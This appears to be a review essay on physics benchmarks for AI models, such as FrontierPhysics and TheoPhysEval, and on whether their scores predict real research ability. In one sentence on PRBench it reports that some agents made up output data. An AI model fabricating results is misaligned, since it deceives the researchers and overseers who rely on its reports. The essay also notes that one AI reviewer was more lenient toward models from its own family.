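GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track. Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of it on the Olympiad track, and the older GPT-5 tied with it on the Research track. When GPT-5.2 used more computing to reason, its score rose from 67.5% to 77% on the Olympiad track and from 18% to 25% on the Research track. Both starting scores are somewhat low for OpenAI's models because the problem writers discarded or reworked problems that the company's internal models did well on.

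On the Research track, models did worst in physics. The track has only 20 physics problems, so a score of 25% has a standard error of up to 10 points, and the ranking is weak evidence that models are worse at physics than at the other subjects. How well people would do is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues did not test any.

### Tasks made from published papers

*PRL-Bench* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 100 papers published in *Physical Review Letters* between August 2025 and March 2026. It includes only theoretical and computational work and excludes anything that needed large datasets or special software. Experts turned each paper into a task with several parts. The model receives the motivation and the goal but has to choose the method. It can run code but cannot search the web, where it might find the paper. *PhysMaster* (2025), which presents the benchmark along with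 an AI system for physics research, adds that the experts altered the papers' results instead of copying them, to reduce the risk of leaked answers.

The tasks award points for both final answers and reasoning steps. In one part of a published example, the solver simulates a quantum system on a 6 × 6 grid after a local disturbance and reports its energy at three later times. All three energies are −34.64316 because total energy is conserved, and the solver earns a separate point for recognising this.

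In the same example, the judge, again GPT-5, must decide how close an answer has to be. One reference answer is 0.2421075221119777, but the simulation method is approximate, and another valid method could give different later digits. The judge's instructions require a "sufficient" match and set no numerical tolerance.

Of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 44.3 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 37.4, and Kimi K2.5 scored lowest, with 33.9. These are average points, so 44.3 does not mean that Gemini completed 44% of the tasks. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain in the benchmark. Gemini's CritPt score tripled after physicists corrected the problems and the grading, so defects could also account for a good share of the points lost here.

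For most models, the judge attributed about half of the errors to a wrong choice of formula or concept, but it labelled 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors as incomplete. Miao and colleagues conclude that models lack specialised knowledge. However, the judge assigns an error type to every answer it marks wrong, so any correct answers it rejects would distort the breakdown of errors.

*PRBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results when given the paper. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%, and no agent completed a reproduction from start to finish. Some agents made up output data. Knowing the method was evidently not enough, because the agents also had to write and debug the simulations.

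### Research workflows with automatic tests

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks based on research workflows, written by experts in the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. An agent works through a text terminal on an isolated computer. A set of tests specific to the task, rather than an AI judge, then checks its output, and the task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and gives this benchmark 15% of the weight in its overall index, compared with 10% for the CritPt v2 Hard Subset.

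The best agents already solve most of the tasks. *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), a December report by BenchFlow, which builds test and training environments for agents, lists scores of 78.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 73.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 22.4%, although it scored 87.5% on corrected CritPt problems.

These totals are nearly useless as measures of physics ability, since only five of the 70 tasks are in physics. An agent that failed all five on every run could still score 93%. A separate physics score would be very noisy, because it would be based on only 15 runs, each worth 6.7 percentage points.

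*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) uses the same format as Terminal-Bench-Science but has agents decide which experiments to run, an important part of research. According to the paper, Terminal-Bench-Science does not test this ability.

### From a supervisor's brief to a manuscript

Of these benchmarks, *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a whole research project. Its 56 tasks come from 42 physicists, and each is based on a project the contributor personally carried out. The projects had to involve at least two weeks of work and lasted about 270 days on average. An agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might write at the start of a project. It then has to search the literature, plan and carry out the work, and submit numerical results with a manuscript. BenchFlow released the benchmark in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version.

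In one task, a row of strontium atoms goes from a disordered to an ordered state as a laser's frequency changes. The agent must find the laser setting at which this would happen in a very long row. It can take measurements on a simulated device that holds at most three atoms, so it must build a model from those measurements, calculate how longer rows behave and extrapolate.

To compare rows of different lengths L, the agent has to multiply a measure of order by a suitable factor. A common choice is L^(1/8), which is right for a system without edges. A row with open ends needs

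$$\left[\sin\frac{\pi}{L+2}\right]^{-1/8}$$

instead. Between L = 7 and L = 11, the first factor grows by 5.8% and the second by 4.6%. One of the automatic tests checks this ratio, so it can catch an agent that took the familiar formula without asking whether it applied.

If the numbers pass every test, the manuscript still has to satisfy a rubric by the task's author. The reviewer is a second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, which can inspect the code and the record of the first agent's work as well as the paper. Some criteria are blockers, and failing any of them fails the task. The others measure quality. Each has a weight w_i from 1 to 10 and receives a mark s_i of 0, 1 or 2. A submission that passes all the tests and blockers gets

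$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i},$$

and any other submission gets zero.

The strontium task has quality criteria for the extrapolation (weight 8), the model of the atoms (8), the synthesis of information (5) and the use of literature (2). If these were the only criteria and a paper earned marks of 2, 1, 1 and 1 out of 2, its score would be 31/46, or 67 out of 100. A manuscript with full marks for quality but one wrong number would score 0.

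The leaderboard uses a simpler figure, the share of runs that pass all tests and blockers. Each model attempts every task three times, for a total of 168 runs, and each run can last up to ten hours.

| Model | Runs that passed the numerical tests | Runs that also passed the blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
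| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 19.6% | 7.1% |

BenchFlow has since listed scores of 33.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 26.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older models in both lists have the same scores in each, so the test conditions were probably the same.

The blockers lower the scores considerably, but they are not the main reason the scores are low. Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of TheoPhysEval's problems. On FrontierPhysics, it got all the numbers right in only 39% of runs, before anyone considered the manuscript. The model can carry out a hard calculation once somebody has specified it, but it is much less reliable when it has to work out which calculation to do.

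You and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by having physicists read the records of 168 GPT-6 Astra runs at xhigh effort. Of the 143 failed runs, 48% lacked rigorous reasoning, 34% lacked expert intuition and 27% had problems with the literature, with some runs given more than one label. Wrong physics was less common. In one typical failure of rigour, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption.

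### How much the scores depend on opinion

The brief for the strontium task mentions a "blockade regime", in which two neighbouring atoms cannot both be in the excited state. You et al. expected a specialist to infer from this that the model needs a certain approximation, or that the agent should discard measurements showing two neighbouring atoms both excited. GPT-6 Astra inferred neither in any of its three runs.

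Reviewers in the CritPt audit treated a missing assumption as a defect if a solver could not infer it, whereas in FrontierPhysics, inferring what the brief leaves out is part of the test. This is realistic, since supervisors leave a lot unsaid, but it makes the result depend on what one physicist thinks every specialist should know. A reviewer from a related field checked each contributor's tasks, which reduces this problem without removing it.

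The audit of GPT-6 Astra's runs suggests that outright grading mistakes are much rarer than on the older benchmarks. Physicists found that nine runs had been wrongly failed, about 6% of all failures. On four older, closed-ended benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues found the model at fault in only 12 of 250 rejected answers. The two audits were not equally strict, however. Outside experts re-graded the older benchmarks, while the FrontierPhysics audit started with reports by the tasks' writers, who may have been slower to find fault with their own work. Correcting the nine mistakes still raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

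Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made almost the same pass-or-fail decisions on an earlier round of GPT-6 Astra's runs. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient with other Claude models, but the published scores come from GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI reviewer, so that leniency cannot explain why Claude models lead.

You et al. also had the reviewer grade the contributors' own papers or manuscripts for 33 tasks, and the average score was 96.2%. This shows that a good paper can satisfy the rubrics, but it is weaker evidence that the rubrics are fair, because each contributor wrote the criteria after doing the research. A better test would grade papers by other physicists who solved the same problem differently.

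### Fewer tasks and more expensive runs

A set of 56 tasks is too small to distinguish models with similar scores. The 95% margin of error for Opus 5.5's score of 27.4% is about 7 to 12 points, depending on how consistently the model passes or fails the same tasks across repeated attempts, so Fable 5.2's 6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is uncertain.

Adding tasks is slow, and You's team accepted fewer than a third of the 182 that physicists submitted. Testing one model can take up to 1,680 hours of agent time, some tasks need graphics processors, and a second agent has to review every submission. Auditing takes even more expert time. The team audited only GPT-6 Astra working as a single agent, because the records become hard to read when an agent delegates work to others. The correction for wrongly failed runs is therefore known only for that model.

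Expert review seems worthwhile for a test that still distinguishes between frontier models, but it is impractical for every new release. Automatic tests like those in Terminal-Bench-Science are a sensible compromise for regular tracking, and experts can then focus on reviewing a small number of complete projects.

### How fast the scores have risen

FrontierPhysics is new, but You and colleagues also ran older models on it, so comparing models from the same product line gives a rough idea of the trend in scores.

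| Product line | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 5.1: 11.3% | 5.2: 33.3% |
| Claude Opus | 5: 9.5% | 5.5: 27.4% |
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 7.1% | 6.1: 19.6% |
| GPT Astra | 6: 23.2% | 6.2: 26.8% |
| Kimi | K3: 2.4% | K3.1 Pro: 6.5% |

Scores nearly tripled in four of the five lines. Fable took about ten weeks, from the beginning of September to November 2026.

Log-odds allow a fairer comparison with closed-ended tests. From GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the log-odds rose by 1.6 on FrontierPhysics, or about 0.4 a month, and by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, or about 0.6 a month. The log-odds of the best score on the original CritPt rose by 0.3 a month during the fastest period, from September 2025 to May 2026. Scores on research-style tasks have therefore risen at least as fast as CritPt scores did, but FrontierPhysics scores are still far lower than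 scores on corrected closed-ended problems.

The comparison is rough because GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 12 of its 168 FrontierPhysics runs. Astra also appears to be a stronger model line than Sol, so part of the gain reflects the choice of model. The starting scores may also be too low, because contributors had to try their tasks on leading agents before submission, and You and colleagues warn that some may have designed tests or rubrics to keep pass rates down.

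FrontierScience's Research track is the exception, since GPT-5.2 scored no higher on it than GPT-5. But both models came out in 2025, and OpenAI's CritPt scores also hardly changed that autumn, so the result is not good evidence that open-ended skills improve more slowly.

Developers can now train models directly for this kind of work. BenchFlow created Feynman-0 Flash by training an open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on research tasks written by physicists. It scored 7.1% on FrontierPhysics, compared with 1.5% for the original model, and 10.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 4.8%. BenchFlow finished the original training tasks before either benchmark appeared. Part of the gain may come from the test conditions, because Feynman-0 Flash had three times the usual time limit. However, BenchFlow also ran both models under the same conditions on Terminal-Bench-Science, and five of the six tasks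 that only the trained model solved were outside physics. Training on physics projects seems to have improved some of its general skills for long tasks.

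## Whether high scores predict success in physics research

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of TheoPhysEval's 50 problems but passed fewer than a quarter of its runs on FrontierPhysics, where the tasks resemble whole projects. To treat a high score on closed-ended problems as evidence of research ability, one needs an argument like this:

1. The model really can solve the problems on the test.
2. Those problems resemble the calculations physicists do in their research.
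3. Calculation is the main obstacle in research, or a model that calculates well can also do the rest.

The first claim is secure for the best models, now that experts have corrected the answer keys and the grading. The second is reasonable for TheoPhysEval because many of its contributors adapted calculations from their own recent papers. Physicists disagree mainly about the third.

### How much of research is calculation

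Chandra and colleagues describe theoretical physics as a sequence of steps. Physicists construct a theory of some part of the world, decide which questions to ask of it, turn those questions into definite calculations, and then do the calculations. TheoPhysEval tests only the last step.

Sous mentions a famous case in which the step before the calculation was the hard one. As a magnet warms towards the temperature T_c at which it loses its magnetism, its atoms influence one another over longer and longer distances. Close to T_c, this distance ξ grows as

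$$\xi\propto|T-T_c|^{-\nu}.$$

By 1970 physicists had a good theory of such magnets and wanted to calculate the exponent ν. The simplest approximation gives 1/2, which is too low, and nobody could do the full calculation in three dimensions. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher used the fact that the problem is much easier in four. They treated the number of dimensions as 4 − ε, with ε a small number, and calculated corrections in powers of ε. For magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, the series begins

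$$\nu=\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{12}+\frac{7\varepsilon^2}{162}+\dots$$

Setting ε to 1 returns to three dimensions. The first two terms give 0.583 and the first three give 0.627, close to the accepted value of 0.630.

Today's best models would probably get the coefficient 7/162 right if a benchmark asked for it, but the question would have to include the original idea of expanding around four dimensions.

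Even a model that never made a mistake would speed up research only as far as calculation was holding it back. Suppose calculation takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and AI makes that part s times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If calculation takes half the time in a research project, speeding up only the calculation can't make the whole project twice as fast, however fast the model is. If calculation takes 95% of the time, the limit is 20 times as fast.

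This formula assumes that physicists keep doing the same projects. A physicist who can test an idea in an hour instead of a month can try many bad ideas to find a good one. Faster calculation could therefore improve the choice of questions too, even if the model has no judgement of its own.

### Why agents have not led a breakthrough

When TheoPhysEval appeared in October 2026, agents had already solved famous open problems in mathematics but had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference.

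Agents are poor at changing direction. Problems often turn out to be too hard, and a good researcher then looks for an easier one that is still interesting, as Wilson and Fisher did when they left three dimensions. Agents also seem to lack "taste". Physicists broadly agree on what makes a problem interesting, though far from completely. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents to propose new problems, the agents focused too much on details that a person might find dull.

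Both reasons come from the team's own experience and conversations. Chandra and colleagues say that they cannot quantify these observations and that other researchers may have seen something different.

TheoPhysEval provides some firmer evidence, though only from three problems. GPT-6 Astra failed these only when it worked offline, and it wrongly rejected two of them as impossible. A test question implies that an answer exists, but researchers don't know this in advance, so an agent that gives up on solvable problems could abandon a good project without anyone noticing.

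Sous describes other weaknesses that emerge over a long project and that a single test question hardly exposes. Agents drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established. They often struggle to find the next useful step even when they know the techniques. Small errors also add up over a project, as they do over a long derivation, unless someone catches them.

The lack of breakthroughs may be partly due to how new the best agents are. GPT-6 Astra came out only weeks before TheoPhysEval, and physicists can take years to recognise a breakthrough. The lack of breakthroughs is therefore better evidence about the models of 2025 and early 2026 than about Astra.

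### The Yale trials on open problems

Ansari and colleagues, who found corrected scores near 90%, also tested GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but they did not fully solve any of the physics problems.

"Several" could be a small number. Zero successes in five problems would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With ten problems, the limit would be 26%.

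AI models also fail at most research problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems before publishing its results in October. The company announced solutions or progress on 372 (about 9%). Given five problems, an agent with that success rate would fail on all of them about 60% of the time.

Ansari and colleagues also found that the agents made considerably less progress on physics than on mathematics. This comparison is more informative than the zero result because it suggests that a method that works in one subject does not carry over easily to the other. However, the physics problems may simply have been harder, and progress on a proof is difficult to compare with progress on a physical explanation.

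An open problem in mathematics usually comes with an exact statement, and everyone can agree whether a proof settles it. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Many open problems in physics are much vaguer. A physicist who asks why some materials superconduct at unusually high temperatures has not specified a calculation or what would count as an answer.

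### What people and AI did in successful projects

Physicists have used AI to obtain new results, and the division of labour differs from one project to the next.

In *Vibe physics* (2026), Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research project using only text prompts. His account appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

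The project was about the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions between electrons and positrons. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of each spray, from 0 for two narrow back-to-back jets to 1 for an even spread in all directions. If only three particles come out, C cannot exceed 3/4, so the simplest calculation predicts a sudden step there. Real collisions produce more particles, which smooth out the step. To describe this properly, the solver has to add up certain large terms from every order of approximation, which is called resummation.

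Schwartz deliberately chose a problem with an established framework and a well-defined goal, at about the level of a second-year graduate student. Claude did the algebra, the programming and the writing, and went through more than 110 drafts. The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year. According to a physics blog's summary, *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), Schwartz says the model needs close checking and supervision.

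Cutting a year to two weeks is a 26-fold speed-up. By the formula above, the parts that Claude accelerated must normally take up at least 96% of a project's time. That is plausible when an expert has already settled the question and the general method, but it cannot be typical of projects where that work is still to be done.

**A formula for gluon scattering.** Gluons are particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on how it spins relative to its motion. Physicists had generally assumed that the simplest amplitudes, called tree amplitudes, are zero when one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions for certain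 alignments of the gluons. These alignments require complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no detector could observe them directly.

According to the research roundup by Anthropic (2026), the physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons and got expressions that quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. A version of GPT-5.2 running in a harness then derived the same formula independently and proved it after about 12 hours. The formula also passed two standard checks, a recursion relation that builds each amplitude from those with fewer gluons and a theorem about what happens when one gluon's energy goes to zero.

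Here the model did more than carry out instructions, because it found a formula that the physicists had not. In a well-known human precedent, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a similarly compact formula for amplitudes with two minus helicities in 1986, and other physicists proved it later. Physicists did not dismiss that guess as mere calculation. But people posed the question about the single-minus amplitudes and decided to look at the special alignments.

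Two of the five authors worked at OpenAI, which stood to benefit from a striking result. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its favourable account is somewhat more credible.

**A search with automatic checks.** Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery*, used Google's Gemini Deep Think to study radiation from cosmic strings. Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. They would give off gravitational waves as they vibrate. The amount of radiation depends on an integral that is hard to solve because parts of it become infinite.

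The researchers chose the integral and built a system that explored many possible derivations. The model proposed the mathematical steps, and a program compared the resulting formulas with numerical values. This method suits integrals because a computer can estimate an integral's value without knowing the formula, and can therefore reject most wrong formulas at once. No such program exists for judging whether a new theory of cosmic strings is interesting.

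Nathaniel Craig, a physicist in California, worked with GPT-6 Astra on the decades-old problem of simulating the Standard Model on a computer. The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Physicists usually simulate such theories by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice. This is difficult for the Standard Model because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that straightforward lattice versions always produce unwanted partner particles, which cancel this difference.

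Later methods avoid the partners but need a consistent rule for adding up all the possible states of the particles. The rule must be gauge invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer whichever of many equivalent mathematical descriptions a physicist chooses. Martin Lüscher found such a rule for a simpler class of theories in the late 1990s. Craig's paper, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), is about the same missing rule.

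Craig is the paper's only author, and Chandra and colleagues list it among projects in which experts used agents, separately from work that agents did autonomously. The problem is much more ambitious than anything in TheoPhysEval, but it was again well defined, because earlier theorists had already identified the missing piece and the conditions it had to meet.

**Half of the Yang–Mills problem.** Among these results, OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists addresses the most famous problem. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced this type of theory in 1954, and physicists now use it to describe every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a blog post, explains that the theory satisfied physicists long ago, but mathematicians want a rigorous proof that it makes sense.

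The official prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI proved only that the theory exists. The proof runs to 1,147 pages and has passed checking, but according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, many see it as confirming what physicists already assumed. A later Huxiu article, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), reports criticism that the result was oversold.

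Both views can be right. The proof is a major achievement in mathematics and required an AI system to do something far beyond any benchmark problem. It is weaker evidence about physics because it does not change the theory's experimental predictions.

Chandra and colleagues also cite a case of autonomous work, von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). Each loop in a quantum calculation adds a layer of correction, and the work grows very quickly with the number of loops. A nine-loop calculation requires an extreme version of the skill that TheoPhysEval measures, so a high score should predict this kind of success.

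In all of these projects, people chose the target and could check the answer without trusting the model. Physicists also publish projects that worked and rarely write about agents that failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these projects. Research groups could fix this by registering a list of open problems before running any agents and then reporting every outcome.

The timing of results also weakens their link to scores. Schwartz worked with Claude Opus 4.5, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored only 12.6% on the original CritPt, or perhaps a third of the problems after allowing for that benchmark's low ceiling. A model can be very useful to an expert long before it scores near 100%, because the expert catches its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, which does score near 100%, has not yet produced a breakthrough of its own.

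### Physicists who think calculation is largely automated

Raju told Kagan-Kans that AI has roughly reached the limit of what people can do in well-defined calculations. Other physicists' use of AI supports his view. Karch keeps agents running around the clock. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, uses OpenAI's models to search the literature and do calculations, and says that many physicists now find AI helpful for calculations that used to be too long.

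In October a Turkish physicist posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Solving an unpublished problem would be more convincing, since the model may have learned from the thesis or from papers based on it. The result still gives a good idea of how much time a physicist could save.

Submissions to the high-energy theory section of the preprint server arXiv were also about 30% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Huxiu. In the previous 20 years, annual growth had never exceeded 8%. This is good evidence that AI has changed how theorists work, but paper counts don't measure discoveries. If agents mostly help people extend known results, the literature could grow quickly without physics advancing much faster.

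Schwartz expects AI to do far more than automate calculation. In a talk that Physics World reported in March 2026, he argued that models are growing about tenfold each year while people are not getting much smarter. He suggested that some problems, such as finding a theory of everything, may be beyond human understanding, as chess is beyond cats. His argument treats a model's number of parameters as a measure of its intelligence, but it is a weak one. Physicists would also need a way to check whether a theory they could not understand was true.

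### Physicists who think judgement and experiment remain the limit

Chang (2026), in a New York Times article republished in Russian as *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, reports several physicists' views on this question. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, argues that only observations and experiments can show whether a theory describes nature, because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Her institute began a project in October to speed up physics research with AI, so she is not opposed to the technology.

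Quantum gravity is the clearest example of a field where better calculation may not be enough. Physicists want a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, but observing its effects would require machines far beyond current technology. Some researchers have already used GPT-6 Astra to develop new proposals, Huxiu reports. An agent may be able to produce dozens of consistent theories, but physicists would have no experiment to choose between them. Better calculation would help only if it revealed a contradiction in some of the theories or a prediction that existing instruments could test.

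The argument that poor judgement limits AI in physics is older, and part of it has not held up. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, June 2025) found critical gaps in models' physical intuition and in their ability to reason reliably. It argued that better prompts alone would not close them and called for agents trained specifically on physics. Little more than a year later, general-purpose agents solved almost all of TheoPhysEval from a single prompt. Lu and colleagues also said that physics requires judgement about approximations, which is much closer to what Sous and Chandra's team still find lacking.

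Judgement and calculation may be hard to separate. Physicists traditionally gain their intuition by doing long calculations as students, which is one reason Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now. If people learn judgement this way, models trained on huge numbers of calculations might develop some too. But a student also gets a supervisor's reactions to bad questions and dead ends, which a training exercise with one correct answer doesn't provide.

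Many of the people in this debate have a stake in it. Karch gets an expensive ChatGPT subscription free from OpenAI. Michael Brenner, who told Chang that there has never been a better time to be a physicist, leads AI research for science at Google. Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who hopes that AI will help physicists build "intellectual skyscrapers", advises Physical Superintelligence, an AI start-up. Physicists who stress human judgement also have an interest, because judgement is the work they would still be paid to do.

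### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument that fits physics well. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

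A model can excel at TheoPhysEval and still choose poor research problems, possibly because calculation is easier to train. A developer can have a program grade millions of calculations and train the model on the results. Developers can't grade the choice of a research problem this way because the problem's value may become clear only after ten years.

The physics scores confirm a wide gap between closed-ended tests and FrontierPhysics, but not that it is growing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 percentage points higher on corrected CritPt problems than on FrontierPhysics, and GPT-6 Astra scored 75 points higher on TheoPhysEval than on FrontierPhysics. The gap narrowed in percentage points but widened slightly in log-odds, from 4.5 to 5.1. Neither change means much, because the two models took different closed-ended tests.

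Parts of FrontierPhysics can be checked, so training can improve models' scores on it, as BenchFlow's experiment with an open model suggests. Models' ability to come up with a worthwhile project from scratch could lag much further behind, and no current physics benchmark measures it.

Huxiu's November article puts physics about six to twelve months behind mathematics. If the difference is only a delay, today's high scores would be an early sign of research ability. Agents solving open problems that nobody had yet turned into calculations would be strong evidence for this. But physics may depend on a kind of judgement that automatic grading cannot train, in which case the delay could be much longer. That would look more likely if calculation scores stayed near 100% for several years and no such solutions appeared.

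### Experimental physics and other sciences

Theoretical physics suits language models because much of the work consists of text, formulas and code. Experimentalists also have to build equipment, notice when it malfunctions and decide whether an odd signal is a discovery or an equipment fault. Text-based benchmarks test very little of this. Speed-ups are also more limited in experimental physics than in theory, because even perfect analysis cannot make a detector collect data faster.

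AI can already help with parts of physics research. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2026), Sarah Demers, a physicist at Yale, describes using it to revisit data from old experiments. Previously, she would have had to revive obsolete computers and lost code to study a new question with such data, which was rarely worth the effort. AI can now help extract information from published plots and poorly organised datasets, though Demers warns that researchers must carefully check that the data are safe to use. This work requires programming and patience more than the kind of derivations tested in CritPt.

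The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that AI is already running laboratory experiments. To show that benchmark scores predict success in such experiments, researchers would have to compare several models on the same equipment and see whether higher-scoring models did better.

Duncombe (2026) reports in *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is planning a model that could be as large and flexible as a language model but would learn from physical data. CERN regards the project as high-risk. If it succeeds, the best AI system for analysing collisions might be unable to read a CritPt problem, and a leaderboard of language models would not include it.

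Smidt (2026) stresses in *Physics Is Different* that the branches of physics differ so much in scale, infrastructure and standards of evidence that machine learning fits some much better than others. Benchmark scores that predict success well in quantum field theory may therefore predict it poorly in biophysics or telescope design.

Some indirect evidence suggests that ability on physics benchmarks transfers to other sciences. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the strongest agents solve most tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, nearly all of which are outside physics. But these tasks are done on a computer, so they don't test whether AI can grow cells, run a clinical trial or find out why a chemical reaction failed.

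Ansari and colleagues suggest that the low published physics scores, if accurate, would point to weaknesses in finance and technology too, because physics combines modelling, mathematics and computation. By the same reasoning, the corrected scores would suggest that AI models are better in those fields than the published scores implied. A trading firm helped carry out the audit, but the audit tested only physics problems. In finance, as in physics, a correct calculation can start from the wrong equation, so an AI model that correctly calculates an option's price may still have chosen a bad description of the market.
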